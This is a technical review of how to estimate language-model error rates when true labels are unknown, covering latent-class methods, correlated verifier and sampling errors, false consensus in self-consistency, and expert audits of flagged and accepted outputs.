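This example assumes that the tests err independently. Without that assumption, the counts establish even less. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show that when language models classify texts whose true labels are unknown, and their errors may depend on one another in any way, the true share of positive cases could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is because wrong answers could fall into the four cells in the same proportions as right answers, in which case any mixture of the two would produce the same counts.

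Assuming that wrong answers are flagged at least as often as right ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, a method with a valid 95% confidence interval must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

### A second population

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply both tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population gives three free frequencies, six in total. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates.

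For language models, the two populations might be grade-school and competition problems. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the table come from grade-school problems, and among 1,000 outputs on competition problems, 350 have low consensus, the verifier rejects 400, and 215 have both warnings. The error rates from the 20% explanation fit these counts exactly if half of the competition answers are wrong. The rates from the 40% explanation don't fit, because about three quarters of the competition answers would have to be wrong to produce that many warnings of each kind, and only about 175 outputs would then be expected to have both.

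Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

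The agreement is encouraging, but this was an easy case. The confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. With disease rates so far apart, treating the Mantoux test as error-free also gave similar estimates for the Tine test.

Six frequencies still leave two solutions, because swapping "diseased" and "healthy" throughout gives an equally good fit. Hui and Walter rule out one solution by assuming that a useful test is positive more often in people with the disease. This assumption can fail for a verifier. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to judge responses to reasoning questions. All seven accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones on the harder question set when they had no reference answer.

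The assumption of equal accuracy across the two populations is also doubtful. A verifier that sometimes rejects sound steps is more likely to reject a long trace than a short one. Competition problems tend to need longer solutions, so using them as the second population would change the verifier's error rate as well as the share of wrong answers.

Another mismatch is that both tests in Hui and Walter's setting detect the same disease, while consensus concerns the answer and step validity concerns the trace. Even if each signal responds only to its own target, there are seven unknowns and only three independent observed frequencies. Four of the unknowns are the signals' error rates, and the other three are the free proportions among the four combinations of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid trace. Each new population adds three frequencies and three unknown proportions, so there are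 always four more unknowns than frequencies.

### When the model and the verifier share a misconception

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. It means that wrong answers on which samples agree are no more likely to pass the verifier than wrong answers on which samples disagree. Suppose a shop raises a \$100 price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The correct result is \$96, but a model might treat the two changes as canceling and answer \$100 in every sample. A verifier trained on similar text might accept the same step, in which case both tests would miss the error for the same reason.

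A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and 100 of those errors come from shared misconceptions that neither test catches. Of the other 100 errors, low consensus flags 60, the verifier flags 70, and both flag the same 42. For simplicity, neither test flags a correct answer in this example.

The verifier caught 70 of the 200 errors, or 35%. An observer who assumes the two signals are independent would estimate that it caught 70%, because it caught 42 of the 60 errors with low consensus. Dividing 70 by 0.7 would then give an estimate of 100 errors in total. According to Walter and Irwig, researchers have used essentially this calculation to estimate how many breast cancers both mammography and physical examination missed.

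The counts don't reveal the mistake, because the 100 missed errors have the same signals as right answers. A second population with the same mix of errors would fit the independence model just as well. More generally, Walter and Irwig explain that tests that tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than independent tests would, so an analysis that assumes independence underestimates their error rates. Vacek, whose 1985 analysis they review, found that the estimated disease rate could be too high or too low.

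Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. By that standard, a program that recomputes arithmetic is better to pair with consensus than another language model is, because its mistakes do not come from training text. But it can check only claims it can execute. Shukla and colleagues require a verifier from another model family, but concede that this would not eliminate correlated errors. Their planned study would measure how strongly the verifier's and model's errors correlate, which requires expert labels.

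### Why more raters may not help

Three tests on one population give seven free frequencies for seven unknowns, so a second population is unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the standard method for this case. Walter and Irwig describe its use on five anesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The algorithm starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to revise the guesses and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

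The method still assumes that raters err independently. Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three radiologists who had examined chest X-rays from 1,692 asbestos workers. One reader missed an estimated 36% of true cases, and the other two missed an estimated 24% and 25%. The first reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors between the other two could also explain the results. A fourth reader would leave enough degrees of freedom to test the model's fit, although they warn that such tests may have little power and that a poor fit can have causes other than correlated errors.

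Asking one verifier to judge an output ten times does not provide ten raters. Zhang and Martinez collected ten judgments per response from each of their models. If the correlation between two judgments of the same response is $\rho$, then $N$ judgments carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On their easier question set $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten judgments worth between 1.07 and 1.81. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even unlimited repetition is worth only two judgments.

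A model that assumed independence underestimated the verifiers' combined error rate in all 42 settings Zhang and Martinez tested. The median shortfall was 0.31 on a scale where a coin toss scores 1. Correlated judgments cluster at 0 out of 10 and 10 out of 10, which an independence model fits with error rates close to zero.

Zhang and Martinez's alternative adds a parameter for the correlation and generally needs at least five judgments per response. On the easier set, its 95% intervals for the share of wrong responses accepted were about twelve times wider than the independence model's. They contained the true value in 90% of settings, while the independence model's never did. On the harder set, the alternative's intervals contained the true value in only 57% of settings.

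Using different models for the votes helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with a plain majority vote among nine models. The two methods' accuracies differed by at most 1.3 percentage points on each of four benchmarks. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly, so that agreement between related judges does not count as independent support.

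*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that, under assumptions that include independence, one can recover the reliability of each model in an ensemble from agreement among pairs and triples of models. The paper cautions that these estimates need not match the models' true chances of being correct. It also notes that independence is awkward when the models themselves supply the list of possible answers, because if two models produced a list containing two answers, they must have disagreed.

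Reweighting the votes cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the entropy of a panel's votes is zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to confidence and predicted popularity, and concludes that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on such internal signals can reliably tell the two cases apart. An external calculation or a reference source can, because it adds information that the votes do not contain.

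### How precise is a silent-failure flag?

Even when the verifier's error rates are known, many of its flags can be wrong. If 150 of 1,000 high-consensus answers are wrong, a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 105 of the wrong answers and 85 of the 850 right ones, so 55% of its 190 flags are correct. The other 810 answers pass, including 45 errors.

Now suppose that shared misconceptions cut the sensitivity to 0.3 while the specificity stays at 0.9. The verifier flags only 45 of the 150 wrong answers, along with the same 85 right ones. Its precision falls to 35%, which is still better than the 15% expected from flagging answers at random, but 105 of the 870 answers it accepts are wrong.

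| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Sensitivity | Flags | Correct flags | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.7 | 190 | 105 (55%) | 45 of 810 (5.6%) |
| 150 | 0.3 | 130 | 45 (35%) | 105 of 870 (12.1%) |
| 50 | 0.7 | 130 | 35 (27%) | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |

The drop from 190 flags to 130 could easily be mistaken for an improvement. If the sensitivity were still 0.7, 130 flags would mean that only 50 answers were wrong. Someone watching only the flags cannot tell whether this is the case or the verifier is missing 105 errors.

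Statistical correction makes the confusion worse if it uses the wrong sensitivity. Walter and Irwig describe a formula, due to Rogan and Gladen, for estimating the share of true cases from a test with known error rates. If $p$ is the share of outputs flagged, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f},$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the share of right answers flagged. With $p = 0.13$, $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.05, or 50 wrong answers. If the true sensitivity is 0.3, the formula gives 0.15, or 150.

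This error is easy to make because researchers usually measure a verifier's sensitivity on errors of all kinds. The silent-failure flag covers only high-consensus errors, a selected group that may be harder to catch. A verifier that caught 80% of scattered errors and 30% of high-consensus ones would have a sensitivity of 70% on a test set where one error in five was high-consensus.

### Rival causes in each cell

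Some of the 85 right answers that the verifier flagged may be unsupported, so not all of these flags are necessarily false alarms. Suppose that 50 of the 850 right answers have invalid traces and the verifier flags 35 of them. The other 50 flags are then false alarms from an over-strict verifier, out of 800 right answers with valid traces.

The precision of the 190 flags now depends on what the detector is supposed to find. It is 55% for wrong answers, 18% for unsupported right answers and 74% for either. The last figure could range from 55%, if all 85 right answers had sound traces, to 100%, if none did, without any change in the signals. The action taken should still differ, because a wrong answer needs replacing, an unsupported right answer needs a better derivation, and a sound output needs nothing.

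An extraction flag is at least as ambiguous. Low consensus with a strong primary trace has several possible causes, and extracting the answer again fixes only one of them.

| Cause of an extraction flag | What happened | Effect of extracting again |
|---|---|---|
| Parser fault | Samples reach the same result, but the parser reads some of them wrongly | Restores agreement |
| Varying reasoning | The primary trace is sound, but other samples contain mistakes | None, because the answers really differ |
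| Ambiguous question | Samples answer different readings of the question | None until someone clarifies the question |
| Lenient verifier | The primary trace contains an error that the verifier missed | Preserves a faulty trace |

The question "How many days are there between March 3 and March 10?" can be read two ways. One trace subtracts 3 from 10 and answers 7. Another counts only the days from March 4 to March 9 and answers 6. Each is sound under its own reading, so a verifier could accept either one while the samples split evenly between 6 and 7. A better parser would not remove the split, because the traces do give different answers.

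The cells without a specific warning also have more than one possible cause. High consensus with strong reasoning may mean that the output is sound or that the model and the verifier have the same misconception. Low consensus with weak reasoning may mean that the model cannot solve the problem, but an ambiguous question combined with an over-strict verifier would produce the same pattern.

### Auditing a sample from each cell

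A modest number of expert labels can settle questions that no amount of unlabeled output can. The experts draw a random sample from each cell and solve each problem without seeing the model's answer. They then read the trace, which lets them separate wrong answers, unsupported right answers and verifier mistakes.

Suppose reviewers audit 100 outputs flagged as silent failures and find 55 wrong answers. The flag's estimated precision is 55%, with an exact 95% binomial interval of 45% to 65%. The lower limit is the precision at which only 2.5% of samples would contain 55 or more errors, and the upper limit is the precision at which only 2.5% would contain 55 or fewer. The weakened verifier's 35% precision falls outside this interval. If the reviewers also find 18 right answers with unsupported reasoning, the remaining 27 flags are false alarms on sound outputs.

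The accepted outputs need an audit as well, because the flagged sample reveals nothing about missed errors. If 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

An error rate of 3% would mean about 24 errors among 810 accepted outputs. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 accepted outputs is strong evidence against the 5.6% error rate in the worked example, at which this would happen only 0.3% of the time, but weak evidence against a rate of 2%, at which it would happen 13% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1% requires checking about 300 accepted outputs and finding no errors.

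Chen and colleagues show how to turn such audits into limits on the overall error rate without assuming independence. In the example, 19% of high-consensus answers have a flag, and at least 45% of those are wrong, so at least 8.5% of high-consensus answers are wrong. At most 65% of the flagged answers and 3% of the accepted 81% are wrong, which puts the upper limit at about 15%. Each audit's limits fail at most 5% of the time, so the whole range holds at least 90% of the time. This guarantee would apply even if the model and the verifier shared every misconception, provided that the reviewers did not.

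The cells must be fixed before the audit, or the analysis must account for how they were chosen. A team that tries many thresholds and reports the one with the best audited precision tends to overstate that precision. Chen and colleagues recommend setting the candidate rules in advance and widening the intervals to cover all of them. They also recommend recording which models gave which verdicts instead of only counting votes. Recording this roughly halved the range of possible answers in their example with three models labeling toxic text. Changing the model, verifier or question mix can alter the error rates, so any such change requires a new audit.

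An audit estimates the error rate of a cell but doesn't show which outputs in it are wrong. Zhang and Martinez gave their statistical model the true labels for 10% of responses. In settings where the verifier accepted right responses more often than wrong ones, the average error in the estimated share of right responses fell from 12 percentage points to 3. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they chose the labeled responses to match the overall mix of right and wrong. The model became no better at ranking the other responses, and its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75. A team that has audited 100 of its 190 flagged answers can therefore expect about half of the remaining 90 to be wrong, but it won't know which ones.

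## Audits of how often repeated answers agree and are wrong

The worked examples above assumed that 5% or 15% of high-consensus answers are wrong. Researchers can measure the real rate by sampling a model many times on questions with gold labels. On hard benchmarks, they have found rates several times higher.

### Fifty samples per question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed coursework by 53 students in a graduate computer science class. The students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) at a temperature of 1, for 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students sampled each question under the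 same conditions.

Ding measured consensus as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, then used Spearman's rank correlation to test how well consensus predicted whether that answer was right. This correlation is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve groups of results, and correcting for the number of tests did not change the finding that it was positive in every group.

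For a system that accepts high-consensus answers, the relevant figure is instead the error rate among those answers. The table gives the GPQA results at a threshold of 80% agreement. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Model and prompt | Wrong, all answers | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
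| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

For the full GPT-4.1, the chance of an error fell only from 52% to 48% (95% interval, 40% to 56%) when at least 80% of samples agreed. Agreement was more informative for the mini model, particularly when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

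A stricter threshold still lets many wrong answers through. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's published data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. In 227 of GPT-4.1's 450 runs on GPQA, all 50 samples gave the same answer, but only 59% of those unanimous answers were right. Zhang and colleagues also tried measuring consensus as the probability that two random samples agree, which takes minority answers into account. This gave an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.770 for the majority share. The entropy formula in RAFS also uses the whole distribution of answers, so it would probably perform about the same.

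When 48% of high-consensus answers are wrong, the four-quadrant rule's "accept" cell is unreliable, even though most of the rule's flags are correct. Among 1,000 such answers, 480 would be wrong. A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 336 of those and 52 right answers, so 87% of its flags would be correct. It would also accept 144 wrong answers, or 24% of the 612 it accepts in total. If shared misconceptions cut its sensitivity to 0.3, 42% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

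### How firm is the 48%?

The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore reran the comparison between GPT-4.1 and the mini model on 48 GPQA questions, with one prompt, a logged version of each model and 20 samples per question. Both models were right on 48% of questions, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini model, so the main pattern of more agreement without more accuracy doesn't depend on the missing records. The rerun gave weaker support to a second claim, that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for the mini model. The gap was 0.18 on GPQA and 0.26 on AIME in the students' data, but only 0.06 in the rerun, too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions. Ding also chose this comparison after seeing earlier analyses.

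Ding suggests that training after pretraining may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit did not test this explanation.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the gold labels. Ding found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabeled, including one for which the models consistently gave a different answer from the gold label. The paper gives no count. If one in ten of GPT-4.1's high-consensus errors came from faulty labels, the error rate would fall to about 43%, which would not change the conclusion.

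Many of the errors recur across students. Ding called a question confidently wrong in a given run if at least 80% of samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of questions were confidently wrong for every student who ran them, and 50% were for at least one. Few students ran each question, so "every student" often means two or three. Even so, the gap suggests that a different prompt or another run would expose some of these errors.

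Zhang and colleagues found similar instability in the mini model. They compared pairs of runs on the same question from different parts of the coursework, and on GPQA the most common answer differed in 40% of pairs. Even when at least 98% of samples agreed in one run, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. On AIME, the most common answer changed in 78% of pairs even when agreement in the first run was at least 84%. Fifty samples from one prompt can therefore make the model's answer look more settled than it is. Spreading the same number of samples over several prompts would give a lower but probably more useful measure of consensus.

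### Agreement on a letter

Repeated answers to a multiple-choice question can also agree because of the order of the options. If a model favors option B when its confidence is low, and every sample lists the options in the same order, the samples will tend to agree on B regardless of which answer is listed there.

Ding tested for this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. GPT-4.1 and the mini model answered each question 50 times in each of three answer orders, the original and two random ones. Shuffling lowered the mini model's majority accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. With so few questions the intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The effect on which answer won the majority is clearer, since the same content won in every order for only 35% of questions with the mini model and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D about 15% of the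 time in both the original and shuffled orders, while an even split would give 25%.

A system can easily keep a preference for one answer position from creating a false consensus by shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by content. But position can't explain all false consensus, because it also occurs on AIME, which has no answer options. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 20% of GPT-4.1's AIME runs with the most agreement and found that the majority answer was right in only 42% of them.

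### How much agreement a fixed preference would produce

Samples can agree on a wrong answer even if each is drawn independently. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, about 60% of the samples in a run of 50 will usually agree on it. Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the agreement in wrong runs comes from stable preferences like this one.

They first built an index of agreement. A run is one set of 50 samples on one question, and it is wrong if its commonest answer is wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of samples that give the commonest answer, $p$ the accuracy of a single sample, and $c$ the number of possible answers. The index is

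$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average of } \alpha \text{ over wrong runs}}{d}, \qquad d = \frac{1-p}{c-1}.$$

The divisor $d$ is the share of samples each wrong answer would receive if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, $p$ is 0.474 and $c$ is 4, so $d$ is about 0.175. The index is 4.94, so on average 87% of samples agree in a wrong run.

They then simulated what the index would be if each question had fixed answer preferences and nothing else tied the samples together:

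1. Set aside one wrong run.
2. Use the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model answers correctly and how its wrong answers divide.
3. Simulate many runs of 50 independent draws with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated runs whose commonest answer is wrong, and calculate their index.
5. Divide the simulated index by the real one.

The result is the share of the observed agreement that fixed preferences reproduce. Since $d$ appears in both indices, it cancels. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the simulated wrong runs have about 79% agreement, so fixed preferences reproduce just over nine tenths of the observed agreement. The first step sets a run aside so that it doesn't help to predict its own agreement.

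| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, students' runs | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models, one protocol | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight results themselves, from three Qwen models and two Gemma models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each model answered every question in four runs of 32 samples, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The shares are slightly above 1 in some cases because the researchers estimated the preferences from only three other runs, which makes simulated agreement a little too high. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data generated from known preferences, they got the same excess to within 0.01.

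A check that spread wrong answers evenly reproduced only 0.34 to 0.55 of GPT-4.1's agreement. Most of the false consensus on GPQA therefore comes from the model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to particular questions. The analysis does not explain this tendency, and shared training data remains a possible cause.

Where the share is near 1, drawing more samples would only measure the same preference more precisely.

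### Model family or sampling protocol?

GPT-4.1 may have a source of agreement that open-weight models lack, or the gap may come from differences in protocol. The data can't separate these explanations, because every GPT-4.1 result comes from students with different prompts, while the open-weight results all come from one fixed protocol. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap, since the largest Qwen model got 22% of its AIME samples right, within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12% to 38%, and its share was still 1.04.

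Varied prompts alone could produce the gap. Suppose the correct answer to an AIME question is 72, but nearly all samples answer 62 with the first student's prompt, 84 with the second's, and 62 with the third's. Without the third run, the model appears evenly divided between 62 and 84. Runs simulated from that mixture have an average agreement of about 56%, while the third run has nearly 100%, so fixed preferences appear to explain only a little over half of the third run's agreement. If all three students had used the same prompt, the other two runs would have looked much like the third, and the share explained would have been close to 1.

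Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by giving each simulated run its own preferences and matching the variation to the differences between real runs. This simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME. Varied preferences are therefore more than enough to explain the remaining agreement, but a simulation that overshoots this far does not show that they are the actual cause. Running GPT-4.1 under the fixed protocol, or the open-weight models with prompts from many people, would show which explanation is right.

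### Wrong answers that different models share

Ding tested whether consensus among one model's samples is easier to trust when a second model agrees, using three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on the same 48 GPQA questions. Opus reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. At the same threshold, 20% of Sonnet's answers were wrong, and Sonnet was slightly more accurate overall, at 63% against 58% for Opus. The pattern resembles the one in the GPT-4.1 family, but the evidence is thin. Ding took only ten samples per question and could not control the temperature, and the 36% for Opus amounts to about 15 questions.

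The wrong answers also overlapped. On 46 questions that both families answered, Ding counted those that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong, then checked how often they chose the same wrong option. Ding estimated how often they would match by chance by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. Models favor some letters over others, so this rate may differ from the one in three expected from random guessing among three wrong options.

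| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the first two results, but it could explain the third. Faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern, since several models could give the right answer and all be marked wrong. On one question, the listed answer was B and all four models answered D. With so few questions, a handful of wrong keys could account for much of the excess.

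The overlap suggests that a verifier from a different model family could still share the model's misconceptions. The counts cover answers, not judgments of steps, so they don't measure how often such a verifier would accept the same faulty step.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a larger test of agreement across models. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and pooled them into 125 votes. The questions all had two possible answers and covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. The team tried a plain majority vote, two rules based on stated confidence, and two based on the models' predictions of how others would vote. No rule consistently beat the average single sample, and on the forecasting questions every rule did about as well as a coin toss.

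This result is weaker evidence against consensus than it first appears. Three of the four benchmarks had 100 questions each and the expert set had 35, so the accuracy estimates are typically uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the study could easily miss a modest gain. Voting did appear to help one model on reading comprehension, from 74% to 80%. The paper presents two-option questions as the most favorable setting for voting, but there is a good argument that they are the least favorable, because voting works best when wrong answers are split among several options and these questions have only one wrong option.

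The team's mathematics results don't have this problem because the answers are open-ended. The team drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong responses. On AIME, the range was 20% to 63%. When several models got the same MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

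Shared knowledge may not be the only reason models agree. The researchers also showed the models 10,000 random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their overall letter preferences would predict. The highest agreement was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Repeated mistakes in code

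Measuring consensus is harder in software because many different texts can express the same solution. *Confident and Wrong* tested four models on 50 real bug reports from Python projects, with five attempts at each, and mainly measured whether the submitted patch passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every attempt, but only 44% passed.

| Model | Patches that passed | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
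|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Five failed submissions could contain five different mistakes. The paper's measurements support a weaker claim than its description of the failed patches as nearly identical. Their average textual overlap was 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Patches for unrelated bugs scored 0.01, but that is a weak baseline because two attempts at the same bug usually edit the same part of the same file. Embedding similarity was 0.80 to 0.91 for the failed patches and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. A comparison with successful patches for the same bug would have been more informative.

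In one case, Claude misunderstood the task the same way in all five runs. A bug report asked for the removal of code that silently converted a user's data to another type, but Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 made the same mistake, and all of its patches failed too.

A consensus score based on matching text would count the five patches as different answers because their wording differs. Consensus would then be low, and the system would not flag a silent failure. To detect the repetition, the system would first have to recognize that the patches do the same thing. The tests are also an imperfect answer key, because a project's test suite can be incomplete.

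### What agreement is good for

Agreement was still positively related to correctness in all twelve of Ding's groups, and high agreement often marked answers that were much more likely than average to be right. Among the 20% of GPT-4.1 nano's AIME runs with the most agreement, the majority answer was right 59% of the time, compared with 16% for a typical single sample. For the mini model with chain-of-thought prompting, the group with the most agreement on each benchmark was right 83% of the time.

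On 50 GPQA questions, Ding also compared agreement with the confidence that the mini model stated and the probability that it assigned to its own answer being true. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and the other two had 0.21 and 0.19. These differences are well within the margin of error, so it is fair to conclude only that agreement did no worse.

Multiple-choice tests may also make agreement look worse than it is. Althoubi points out that no signal from a model's own output can separate a lucky guess from knowledge. If a model that gets 38.6% of four-option questions right knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, it knows about 18% and guesses another 20.5% correctly. More than half of its right answers are then luck, and no confidence signal could achieve an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605 for this model, which is mediocre but better than it looks.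 The argument does not apply to GPT-4.1's unanimous answers, because random guesses would not agree 50 times out of 50.

The clearest practical use of agreement is deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. It needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, a 60% reduction, and left the error rate of the majority vote unchanged. With chain-of-thought prompting, the reduction was 82%. The rule works because early agreement predicts which answer will win the full vote, which is easier than predicting whether that answer is right. Wrong answers that would win after 50 samples therefore also win after 20.

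*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The rule drew eight samples per question, stopped if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise drew the full 64. It used 63% as many samples as a full vote for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote's.

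The main exception to the positive pattern is in the same paper. Llama's majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time in its highest-agreement group, worse than in its lowest-agreement group. A single Llama sample was right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, so there was little reason for agreement to indicate a right answer. Qwen's highest-agreement answers were right 52.5% of the time. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly because that chance increased greatly on a few questions.

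Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement questions to a larger model. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% when the mini model answered everything. The larger model was no more accurate on these questions, so sending it the hard ones did not improve accuracy.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Ding's main audit left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi filled part of that gap by testing two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, which kept everything else about each model constant. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode.

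He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If six samples are wrong and four of them say 62 while two say 27, then 7 of the 15 pairs match, which gives 0.47. This figure was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark. For example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one on MATH-500. The increase persisted in all nine comparisons that he could restrict to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so it is not just a side effect of having fewer and harder problems left to get wrong.

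Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a strong signal overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the smaller model on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other four benchmarks, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. A reasoning model therefore gives fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are more likely to repeat across samples and so escape a consensus check.

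These results come from open-weight models, and none of the audits covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest proprietary model with published agreement figures here is Claude Opus 4.7, on Ding's small set of questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to add three reasoning models through hosted services on a small budget but could not evaluate any of them. A better audit would log the model version, vary the prompt deliberately, include open-ended questions and have experts recheck the answer key wherever the samples agree on an answer it marks wrong. It would also need to separate real disagreement from answers that a parser failed to read, which were common among the AIME errors in Ding's data.

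Until such an audit exists, there is no good reason to apply the 48% error rate to a stronger model, because it comes from a model that got about half of the questions wrong. If a newer model got 95% of its answers right and reached high consensus on 90% of questions, at most 5.6% of its high-consensus answers could be wrong. The verifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would then have a precision of at most 29% on those answers, so most of its alarms would be false.

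## Experiments on detecting wrong answers that repeat

When every sample gives the same answer, consensus is 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. A detector then needs other evidence, such as the model's token probabilities, its evaluation of its own answer, its internal activations or a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared these signals on wrong answers that repeat and those that vary.

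### A strict definition of repetition

The procedure starts with the model's greedy answer. If it is wrong, the model answers the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Two answers mean the same if an entailment model classifies each as implying the other. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers against gold labels, and a manual check of 300 found one disagreement.

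An error counts as consistent only if all 15 samples match, which happens in just 46% of attempts when a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Lowering the temperature can make a full match more likely. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and only one alternative, sampling at 0.5 raises the chance that all 15 samples match it from about 4% to 40%. The resulting counts are therefore not comparable with Ding's, which were made at temperature 1 with an 80% threshold.

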